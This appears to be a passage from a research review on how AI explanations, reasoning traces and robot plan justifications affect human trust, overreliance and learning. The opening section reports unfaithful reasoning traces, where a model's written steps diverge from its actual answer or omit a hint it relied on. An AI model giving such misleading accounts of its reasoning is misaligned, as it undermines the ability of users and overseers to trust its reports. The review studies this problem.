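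Sometimes a model's written reasoning reaches a different answer from the one the model favours. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a physics question on which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the correct option, 1.58 metres per second, a probability of at least 89% throughout its 15 steps, but its written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved, inserted an error into one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the written steps, the error should carry through to it. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, this happened in 4% of cases on school mathematics, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on harder reasoning tasks. Most of the variation came from task difficulty, and only a little from the type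 of error.

Both approaches suggest that traces influence the answer more when the problem is hard for the model. The exam problems that Palod and colleagues used were probably hard enough for R1's trace to have had some influence. But a trace can still be unfaithful even if the model depends on every step in it, because the model can also depend on a hint that it never mentions.

### Reading a trace as a record

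People can treat a trace as an argument for the answer or as a record of how the model reached it. For an argument, only the correctness of the steps matters, so a reader who can follow a proof can accept the result even if the model found it some other way. A reader who can't check the steps can only treat the trace as a record, and takes the appearance of careful work as a sign that the model worked carefully. Unfaithfulness therefore matters most to the people Palod and colleagues studied. They can't rule out an influence on the answer just because the trace never mentions it. An arithmetic error in the trace would give them a reason to doubt the final answer, but it wouldn't prove the answer wrong, as Llama's physics question shows.

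Readers also misjudge which parts of a trace affected the rest. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and recorded whether the model then generated a later sentence with a different meaning. They then showed 80 graduates a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. No participant reached 50%, and neither a scientific background nor more time on a question helped.

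The test is stricter than most users need. In one question, the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice is a filler remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model began its next sentence differently, but this doesn't show that its final answer would have changed. The result is strong evidence that people can't reconstruct how a trace unfolded, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model gave its answer.

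A trace might remind users that the AI left out something only they know, even if they have no insight into the model. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who made simulated hiring decisions. The AI, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, received each candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the correct decision, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants made each decision alone, then again after seeing the AI's advice. One group saw only the recommendation, and the others also saw a short or long edited version of the AI's reasoning.

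Reasoning made people follow the AI's recommendations more often, even when they knew what information it lacked. In the second half, final decisions agreed with the recommendation 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. People in every group used the extra rating, which improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 points with the long one. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI had all the information that people had, so part of the gap in improvement may reflect a higher starting point. The gap was also small compared with the benefit of the extra rating. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference to agreement, so shortening it is unlikely to solve the problem.

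### Timing, correctness and stated certainty

If people judge an explanation partly by how it looks, its presentation could matter as much as its content. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 68 people that varied when written rationales appeared, whether they were correct, and how certain they sounded. Each participant answered six factual questions with an AI's help. Depending on the participant's group, the rationales appeared together with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant pressed a button. Three of the rationales were correct and three contained a planted error. Within each set of three, one ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one with a sentence expressing doubt, and one with neither.

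Correctness here refers to the rationale, not the answer. In Sun and colleagues' example, the AI rightly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed rationale begins by placing the city in California. Rejecting such an answer because of its rationale would be underreliance. The table shows the average results.

| | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
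|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| States certainty | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No statement | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| States doubt | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

Participants noticed many of the flaws, since trust and acceptance fell significantly. Some wrote that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary even when the answer seemed right. They still accepted 86% of answers with a flawed rationale, which is reasonable if they already knew the answer, such as where Miami is.

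A closing sentence expressing certainty or doubt affected acceptance more than a factual error in the reasoning did. Acceptance was 12 percentage points higher when the rationale ended with certainty rather than doubt, and 8 points higher when the rationale was correct rather than flawed. The researchers added each kind of sentence to correct and flawed rationales equally often, so the sentences gave no indication of a rationale's quality. Several participants nevertheless said that statements of uncertainty had helped them decide how much to trust the AI.

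Timing had no significant effect on acceptance, which was 89% when the rationale appeared at once, 95% after a delay and 88% on request. With only 22 or 23 people per format, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points, and participants who had to press a button to see the rationale may not always have read it. Every format also offered a rationale, so Sun and colleagues can't tell whether people would have accepted more or fewer answers without one.

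## Rationales in picture puzzles, logic questions and chess

Measuring what a rationale adds to an answer requires also showing people the answer alone. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this in three studies. The first two used picture puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle shows eight panels that follow a pattern, and the solver picks the missing ninth panel from eight candidates.

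### An answer first, then an explanation

In the first study, 27 master's students answered each puzzle alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, and could revise their answer and rating after each. In one block of puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, supplied the answers and written rationales. In the other block, DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, supplied the answers, and the explanations were heatmaps of the image regions that most affected its output.

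| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence did not increase until they saw the explanation (p = 0.010), which did not improve their accuracy further (p = 0.960). Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the explanation helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right, with the two effects cancelling out in the average. After the explanation, participants' accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right.

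Unfounded confidence could matter if it makes people harder to correct. In 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest.

Participants had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation, so the three-stage design may underestimate the effect of a rationale shown together with the AI's answer. No group got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so the extra time may account for some of the small rise in confidence.

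### Puzzles and law-school questions

In the second study, Cohen and colleagues avoided repeated answers by giving each person at most one kind of help. They put 100 students into five groups of 20, and each student attempted ten hard puzzles. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no form of help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

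Students who saw Claude's rationales accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones (13 of 80). Those who instead saw the probability that the AI gave to each option corrected 37.5% (30 of 80). The overall difference in correction rates between the AI groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the groups did not all get advice from the same model. Claude advised the rationale group, DCNet advised the heatmap and probability groups, and the bare-answer group saw five answers from each. Cohen and colleagues also selected the puzzles separately for each condition, so that the AI would be right on exactly six of the ten. Claude's mistakes may have been more plausible than DCNet's, or Claude may have made them on harder puzzles.

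The third study used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Another 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions with four options each. This time one model, ChatGPT-5, supplied the answers, and it was again right on six. One group saw ChatGPT-5's rationales, and another saw human-written rationales based on a commercial preparation guide.

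| Display | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI rationales raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over the answer alone. Two thirds of this gain came from accepting more right answers (0.6 × 26.7 = 16 points) and one third from correcting more wrong ones (0.4 × 20 = 8 points). Accepting every answer would have scored 60%, and only the group with AI rationales beat that, so blind agreement can't explain the result, although it could explain many of the gains in earlier experiments.

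The improvement in accuracy over each of the other groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The evidence on error recovery is weaker. It rests on four questions, on which the rationale group corrected 38 mistakes out of 80 and the bare-answer group corrected 22. The paper also reports the same test statistic and effect size for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them. We can't tell from the study whether the bare answers helped or hurt, because no group answered the LSAT questions alone.

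The puzzle and LSAT results may differ because of the format of the explanations rather than the subject matter. Cohen and colleagues asked Claude to explain its best choice on each puzzle in three or four lines, but asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four LSAT options in one or two sentences each. They showed the output unedited, so readers probably saw a case for or against every LSAT option. A student who found the dismissal of option C unconvincing would know where to look for a mistake, but an argument for option A alone would not point them to one of the other options.

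Language could also matter. The LSAT rationales discussed a text in words, while the puzzle rationales required readers to match words to shapes. The students also took the tests in English, and the researchers required them to know the language but did not check their proficiency. The LSAT rationales may have helped some of them partly by restating a difficult passage more plainly.

The probabilities likely failed on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities, so people had little warning of its mistakes.

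### When checking is cheaper than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), an influential account of such mixed results, argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In its example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must solve the maze to check this. If the AI draws its path, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

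Fok and Weld looked for cases in which a person and an AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. They listed 29 results from earlier experiments and judged whether each explanation had allowed people to verify the answer. In all five cases where it had, the team outperformed both. In the other 24, the team either did not outperform both or did equally well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known. A stronger test would be to predict from the explanation alone whether it will help.

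*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) made such predictions by treating overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of solving or checking a problem against the benefit of getting it right. For example, suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer is worth 20 minutes of effort. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is then worth 16 minutes (0.8 × 20). Solving the problem alone is worth 20 minus the minutes it takes. Checking takes some minutes on every problem, plus the time to solve the one in five that the AI got wrong.

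| | Accept unchecked | Solve alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute to solve, 1 to check | 16 | **19** | 18.8 |
| 6 minutes to solve, 1 to check | 16 | 14 | **17.8** |
| 6 minutes to solve, 5 to check | **16** | 14 | 13.8 |

On the easy problem, people do best by solving it themselves, so an explanation makes no difference to overreliance. On the hard problem, they would accept the AI's answer unless the explanation was quick to check. If a correct answer were worth 40 minutes instead of 20, solving the hard problem alone (34) would be better than accepting the answer unchecked (32), so higher stakes should also reduce overreliance.

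Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning with mazes that had four possible exits and an AI that was right 80% of the time. A highlighted path did not change overreliance on small and medium mazes but reduced it on the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to follow than the path, and people who got them overrelied about as much as people who saw only the AI's answer. A 50-cent bonus per correct maze led to less overreliance than a one-cent bonus. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

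The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because the researchers made every wrong path cross a wall, so anyone who followed the line to the end was certain to find the mistake. A written rationale for a wrong answer, by contrast, may contain no visible flaw.

The account fits the puzzle study well, because a verbal description of shapes resembles written directions through a maze in that the reader has to map each word onto a picture. It fits the LSAT study less easily. Fok and Weld's list includes the earlier logical reasoning experiment from which Cohen and colleagues took their expert rationales, and Fok and Weld judged that those rationales did not enable verification. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise estimate that reading a rationale for a question about a text takes about as much effort as answering the question.

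The account might still hold, because ChatGPT-5 commented on every option. Fok and Weld consider a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. They conjecture that drawing the path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would, because people could then compare them. The LSAT result is what we would expect if they are right. But Cohen and colleagues didn't vary how many options the rationale covered, and they report no measure of how long students took to check it. To test the conjecture directly, researchers could give two groups the same questions and answers, with comments on every option for one group and only on the chosen option for the other, and time both groups.

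### Explanations alongside the evidence

If explanations help by making answers cheaper to check, they should add little when people already have an easy way to check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, ran an experiment that bears on this. They asked 208 people to consider eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. (The link between trust and reliance that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports comes from the same experiment.)

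One group saw a rationale for the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, for instance because the documents conflicted. A third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. The "difference" column, calculated from the published rates, measures discrimination.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Difference (points) | Opened all the evidence |
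|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
| Rationale for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Participants with a written explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, but they told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as the others. For them, the explanation seems to have replaced some of the evidence without doing harm. Some said they compared the explanation with the evidence and became suspicious when the two didn't match.

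The checking-effort account would predict this result, but the result doesn't strongly support it. All three groups had the evidence, so Warren and colleagues can't show how much the evidence itself helped. Their participants were also unusually willing to read it. Only three of the 208 never opened a document, whereas people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources in 10% to 28% of cases. This was probably because the documents were on the same screen, though the instructions also framed the task as deciding whether to release an assessment.

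An explanation is riskier when it replaces the evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as the location of a study. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model prompted to justify the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations made people faster. The group with the paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as the group with the full article, but the group with the explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more errors.

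Speed alone is therefore a poor sign that an explanation has made checking easier. The paragraphs and the explanation were both quick to read. The paragraphs came from the article and could contradict the AI's answer, but the explanation mostly argued for the answer, so reading it did little to check it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes a similar distinction and proposes to measure directly whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This would also avoid having to classify explanations after the results are in. The account gives little reason to expect a rationale to help when people have neither the evidence nor the knowledge to check the answer, as with the exam problems in the previous section.

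### Learning to decide without the AI

A rationale that doesn't improve the current decision might still teach people something they can use later. AI help in general doesn't reliably do this. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 available for the first 12. Everyone did the last three problems alone, and those who had used the version with AI did worse and were less persistent. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that players of a board game finished with 27.3 of 64 discs with AI help and 21.5 without it, but those who had been helped had no reliable advantage in later rounds played alone. The players who did best with the AI tended to do worse alone. Neither study compared kinds of explanation, so neither shows whether a good rationale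 could have prevented the loss in performance.

An early attempt to teach through rationales used chess. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, started from Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than most human players. Stockfish scores positions with a weighted sum of more than 100 factors, such as how many legal moves a player has or how exposed the king is. Das and Chernova's algorithm turned these scores into sentences in four steps:

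1. Take the move that Stockfish recommends and break its score down into the separate factors.
2. Put the factors on a common scale, so that their weights can be compared.
3. Sort them by weight and keep the few that count most.
4. Write a sentence for each, worded as a reason for the move or, if the player is considering a poor move, as a warning against it.

A second version of the algorithm also included whether the move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate. Any chess teacher would mention these facts, but they are not factors in the scoring formula. The second version gave them more weight than Stockfish's own factors.

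Sixty non-expert players took part on three consecutive days. Each day they played three short endgames without help, three with the help assigned to their group, and three without help again. One group got no help, another saw the best move highlighted, and the other two each saw the highlighted move with rationales from one version of the algorithm. Das and Chernova measured learning by how well people played in the games without help.

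Rationales based only on Stockfish's factors did not lead to significantly better play than highlighted moves or no help. Players who got the expanded rationales won more often than players who saw highlighted moves or got no help. Their individual moves were significantly better than those of players without help, but not significantly better than those of players who saw highlighted moves.

The two rationale groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that the added chess knowledge made the difference. With about 15 players per group, though, it could easily have missed a real difference between them. If the added facts did help, the more useful rationales were also the less faithful ones, since some of their reasons came from outside the formula that scored the moves. A beginner probably learns more from being told that a move threatens checkmate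 than from an exact account of how a program weighs mobility.

Both versions explained the recommended move without regard to what the player had been thinking. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to address the mistake that a learner was likely to make. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary one-sided rationale lists everything in favour of pilates. In the contrastive rationale, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

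To produce such a rationale, the researchers built two scoring models. Each gave an exercise a weighted score for how well it fitted the person's fitness, goals and preferences. One model learned its weights from an exercise scientist's choices, the other from the choices of ordinary people. The second model's favourite, other than the exercise the AI recommended, served as the likely human mistake. The system then compared the two exercises factor by factor, using the expert's weights:

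difference on a factor = expert weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

A positive difference favours the AI's choice and a negative one favours the human choice. The explanation omits factors on which the two exercises tie, which keeps it short. GPT-4 turned the remaining factors into prose.

The analysis included 628 people in five groups. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with the help assigned to their group, then another five alone. The AI was right on about 71% of the 14 questions. The table shows accuracy on the last five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five, and overreliance while they had the AI's help.

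| Help | Later accuracy alone | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided rationale | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |

People who saw the contrast with a likely mistake learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided rationales (p = 0.02). The gain was 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. Buçinca and colleagues measured it immediately afterwards, so how long it lasts is unknown. The evidence that the rationale has to anticipate the right mistake is weaker, because the advantage over a random contrast was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and comparing any two exercises may teach people something about both.

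The comparison with the group that had no AI needs some caution. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% with the AI's help, reasoning that they might have misunderstood the task, but describe no such rule for people without AI. This could have made the AI groups look better, although the adjustment for earlier scores limits the problem. The exclusions matter less when comparing kinds of rationale, since the same rule applied to all those groups.

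Better learning did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI on the same kind of question. The design made these errors hard to catch because whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the alternative in the predicted contrast was also wrong, and usually less tempting. Participants were comparing two bad options and tended to take the better one. Offering the correct exercise as the alternative might have helped them, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test this.

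How competent participants felt after the task did not correlate with how much they had improved.

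## Justifying a robot's plan to someone who expected another

In the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues, each contrast addressed a choice the learner would probably have made. Justifying a robot's plan is similar, except that the person may also be wrong about the situation. Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building while its commander follows its progress from outside, using a map made before the damage. The robot takes a long route when her map shows a shorter one, so she can't tell whether it has made a mistake or detected an obstacle she doesn't know about.

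In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should explain its plan by correcting the person's model of the situation. Earlier planning systems mostly explained a plan in terms of their own model, which only helps people who already share it.

The robot's model is the description of the problem that its planner uses: the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with each action's conditions, effects and cost. The person's model is what the person believes about the same things. A plan is optimal in a model if it reaches the goal at the lowest possible cost according to that model. If the two models differ, a plan can be optimal in the robot's model but wasteful, or even impossible, in the person's.

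In model reconciliation, an explanation is a set of corrections that bring the person's model closer to the robot's. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model:

cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model

A complete explanation is minimal if no smaller set of corrections would also be complete. The robot can sometimes avoid explaining by taking the route the person expects (*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, 2019), but that route may be slower or impassable.

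### Finding the smallest set of corrections

Suppose the commander's map shows three open routes to an injured person: a north corridor that takes 4 minutes, a middle one that takes 6 and a south one that takes 8. Rubble now blocks the north and middle corridors, and a storeroom door off the south corridor has jammed. The robot's map includes all three changes, so its planner chooses the south corridor.

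The search for an explanation starts from the commander's map:

1. Find the fastest route on the map. If no route is faster than the robot's, stop.
2. Otherwise, make new versions of the map, each with one more correction.
3. Repeat with the new versions, always taking those with the fewest corrections first.

| Corrections to the commander's map | Fastest route on it | Is the robot's route optimal? |
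|---|---|---|
| None | North, 4 minutes | No |
| Rubble in the north corridor | Middle, 6 minutes | No |
| Rubble in the middle corridor | North, 4 minutes | No |
| Jammed storeroom door | North, 4 minutes | No |
| Rubble in the north and middle corridors | South, 8 minutes | Yes |

An explanation that mentioned only the rubble in the north corridor would be incomplete, because it would rule out the route the commander expected but leave the middle corridor looking 2 minutes faster than the south one. Listing all three changes would be complete but not minimal, because the jammed door doesn't affect the choice of route.

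The search can take a long time, since n differences between the models give 2ⁿ possible sets of corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues speed it up by first trying corrections that affect the robot's plan or the plan the person would expect. Even so, on one block-stacking problem their program took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. How much a minimal explanation can leave out also varies. In their tests, it contained two or three of ten differences for block-stacking problems, but four or five of five for delivery.

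A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. If someone who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm, it is enough to tell them that it must do so before driving. But if they later learn that the torso must also be low, they will expect a separate crouching step. Telling them that the torso must be low for driving and that tucking in the arm lowers it avoids this problem. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if it stays complete whatever other differences the person learns about.

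The method assumes that the robot has an accurate description of the person's model, and that the person can find an optimal plan as reliably as the planner. The corrections are faithful because they come from the model that produced the plan, but the plan may not be the best one if that model is wrong. For example, if the robot's sensors had mistaken a shadow for rubble, a complete explanation would replace the commander's correct map with a wrong one and make a needless detour look optimal to her.

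### People as robots and as commanders

A follow-up paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), reports two experiments with mock search-and-rescue maps. In one, 22 people played the robot. They saw the true map, a plan and a teammate's outdated map, and had to mark changes on the outdated map until it showed that the plan was correct and optimal.

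Twelve participants could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal complete explanations. People therefore don't seem to leave out irrelevant corrections unless they have a reason to, at least when the maps are small and they have plenty of time. The experiment can't show that people would naturally explain a plan by correcting someone's map, because participants were told to do so. Some added written comments, for example comparing the costs of different routes.

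In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander on 12 maps. For each map, they saw the robot's plan and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation first, or skip the map. The scoring was:

- 50 points for a correct judgement
- minus 20 points for calling an optimal plan suboptimal, or the reverse
- minus 5 points for asking for an explanation
- minus 400 points for accepting a plan that could not work

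Every participant received $10, and those who scored at least 540 points received another $10. A participant who asked for an explanation on all 12 maps could still earn the bonus, since always judging correctly would give exactly 540 points (12 × 45). No plan was actually unworkable, and Chakraborti and colleagues announced the 400-point penalty to discourage guessing.

People who asked for an explanation of the robot's optimal plan randomly received a minimal complete explanation, a list of all differences, or a partial explanation. The partial explanation showed that the plan would work and compared it with one route the person might have expected. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), this was not enough to show that the plan was optimal, just as mentioning only the north corridor was not enough in the example above.

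Most people who asked for an explanation recognised the plan as optimal when the explanation was complete, and as workable but possibly not optimal when it was incomplete. This suggests that people can reason with corrections to a map and notice when those corrections don't rule out a better route.

However, the result is hard to interpret as decision quality because of how the researchers scored answers given after incomplete explanations. The robot's plan was optimal in those cases too, but they counted "merely workable" as correct because the explanation couldn't support a stronger conclusion. The result for incomplete explanations also rests on fewer than 30 judgements, if a third of participants were assigned partial explanations and about 60% asked for them. Chakraborti and colleagues report accuracy only for people who chose to ask, and no group had to judge the plans without access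 to explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations improved people's judgements.

About 40% of the time, people didn't ask for an explanation when the robot's plan was suboptimal on their own map, although the theory predicts that they should. Chakraborti and colleagues think this was probably because people are imperfect planners. A commander who overlooks the shorter route on her map has no reason to question the detour. A robot that explains itself only on request would therefore leave some misunderstandings uncorrected.

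When the plan was already optimal on their map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. They may have been unsure that they had found the best route, and 5 points was little to give up for reassurance when 400 were apparently at risk.

In the questionnaire afterwards, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. Every plan worked and every participant could ask for explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations or the plans' success raised their trust.

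The search treats all corrections as equally useful, but people may find some more useful than others. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types* (2019) found that people preferred corrections about an action's effects over logically equivalent ones. A planner could account for this by penalizing the less helpful corrections in its search.

### Contrasts with other routes

If the person names the alternative they expected, a robot can explain its plan without a full description of the person's model. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question such as "Why not the middle corridor?" as a constraint added to the planning problem. The planner solves the problem again with that constraint, and the person can compare the two plans. In this example, the planner would find no route through the middle corridor. Contrastive explanations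 can also refer to an agent's beliefs and goals, as in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026).

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tested contrasts that their software chose without asking the person. In their example, a robot crosses a grid and has a 10% chance of staying put whenever it tries to move. From one square, moving east leaves an expected distance of 5.7 squares to the destination, while moving south leaves 9.7. The software marks the square as critical if the difference between these distances exceeds a threshold. It can then justify moving east on the grounds that this leads to the shortest route, or that it keeps more choices open later.

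In one study, 100 people saw three maps with an optimal route on each, along with seven displays that ranged from no explanation to a full contrastive one. They rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct.

The "shortest route" reason raised ratings of both understanding and trust compared with just stating the move. The "most flexible route" reason raised understanding but hardly affected trust, perhaps because people cared more about reaching the destination than about keeping options open. Describing only the critical moves saved time but lowered understanding and trust compared with listing every move. When participants chose between these two, 58% preferred the full list and 26% the critical moves. Like the people who marked every difference on the rescue maps, they seem to have wanted more information than they strictly needed.

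On average, people trusted the explanation that combined both reasons and covered only critical moves more than a plain list of moves. But the study can't show whether people would have trusted a false reason just as much, because all the routes were optimal. The statistical tests also treated 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21 of them, so the reported significance levels are unreliable.

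### Rules that the robot followed or broke

Sometimes both the person and the planner know of an alternative that looks better, but a rule forbids it. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) use the example of a shopping robot whose owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one, and its rule against taking anything without paying is more important than its rule to bring everything the owner wants.

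The planner counts how many items would break each rule under each course of action:

| Course of action | Items taken without paying | Wanted items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and take the glasses too | 1 | 0 |

The ranking is strict, so no number of extra items could make up for one theft. The robot buys the glasses. If the owner asks why it did not bring everything, it answers that it could have done so only by breaking a more important rule. The owner can then ask what it would have done instead, which rule that would have broken and why that would have been worse. These answers are also a faithful value disclosure, because the planner uses the same ranking to choose its actions.

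Kasenberg and colleagues had 89 people each read one of three versions of dialogues with the robot. In one, the robot gave the full justification in natural English. In another, it gave the same content in clumsy sentences translated almost literally from logical formulas. In the third, it gave only vague answers, for example saying that the alternative would have broken more important rules but not which ones.

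Participants then rated how much they agreed that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it made decisions, and trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way. The natural version scored higher than both others on the two statements about understanding. It also earned significantly more trust than the clumsy version (p = 0.004), but its advantage over the vague version was not quite significant (p = 0.060). The clumsy and vague versions did not differ significantly on any rating, so naming the rules seems to have helped only when people could easily read them.

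The robot obeyed its more important rule in every dialogue, so readers had good reason to believe it followed norms. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* tested a harder case in three experiments with 3,596 people. The robots had to break one norm to uphold another, and some people thought they had chosen wrongly. A justification that named the norms and values behind the action reduced disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than an explanation that gave a reason for the action without mentioning them. This held even when the person disagreed with the action, so someone who trusts a robot more after a justification may still think its plan was wrong.

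The trust results for corrections, contrasts and rules can't be ranked against each other because participants rated different things in each study. In the rescue game, they rated whether their trust in the robot had grown. In the grid study, they rated whether an explanation was correct, and in the shopping study, whether the robot would obey norms. None of these ratings measures whether people would reject a bad plan.

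### When the plan is wrong

The rescue game contained no unworkable plans, every route in the grid study was optimal, and the shopping robot always made the best choice under its rules, so none of these studies could test whether people over-rely on a faulty plan. Most newer work has not tested this either, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still cites the rescue-map experiments as evidence that people understand model reconciliation.

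In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), thirty people judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. A conventional planning program produced only correct plans, while half of GPT-4o's were wrong. Each participant judged two plans in each of four conditions.

| Planner | Plans judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Conventional program | 88% |
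| GPT-4o | 76% |
| GPT-4o with explanation | 88% |
| GPT-4o with a chance to have the plan revised | 69% |

Explanations significantly improved people's judgements of GPT-4o's plans (p = 0.020), but they did so by revealing whether each plan was correct. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and when a plan was wrong, they also described the error, such as a ball that the robot had failed to move. People given explanations read them before accepting or rejecting the plan, while the others learned the answer only after deciding. A planner could write such explanations reliably only if it could already detect which of its plans were wrong. The more realistic danger is a planner that confidently justifies a faulty plan, which this study did not test.

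The explanations made no significant difference to trust. In the revision condition, participants picked a step and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Their average trust afterwards was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o's plans without revision or explanation. They also judged fewer plans correctly, but neither difference was significant. The paper suggests that people may check a plan less carefully after a chance to revise it.

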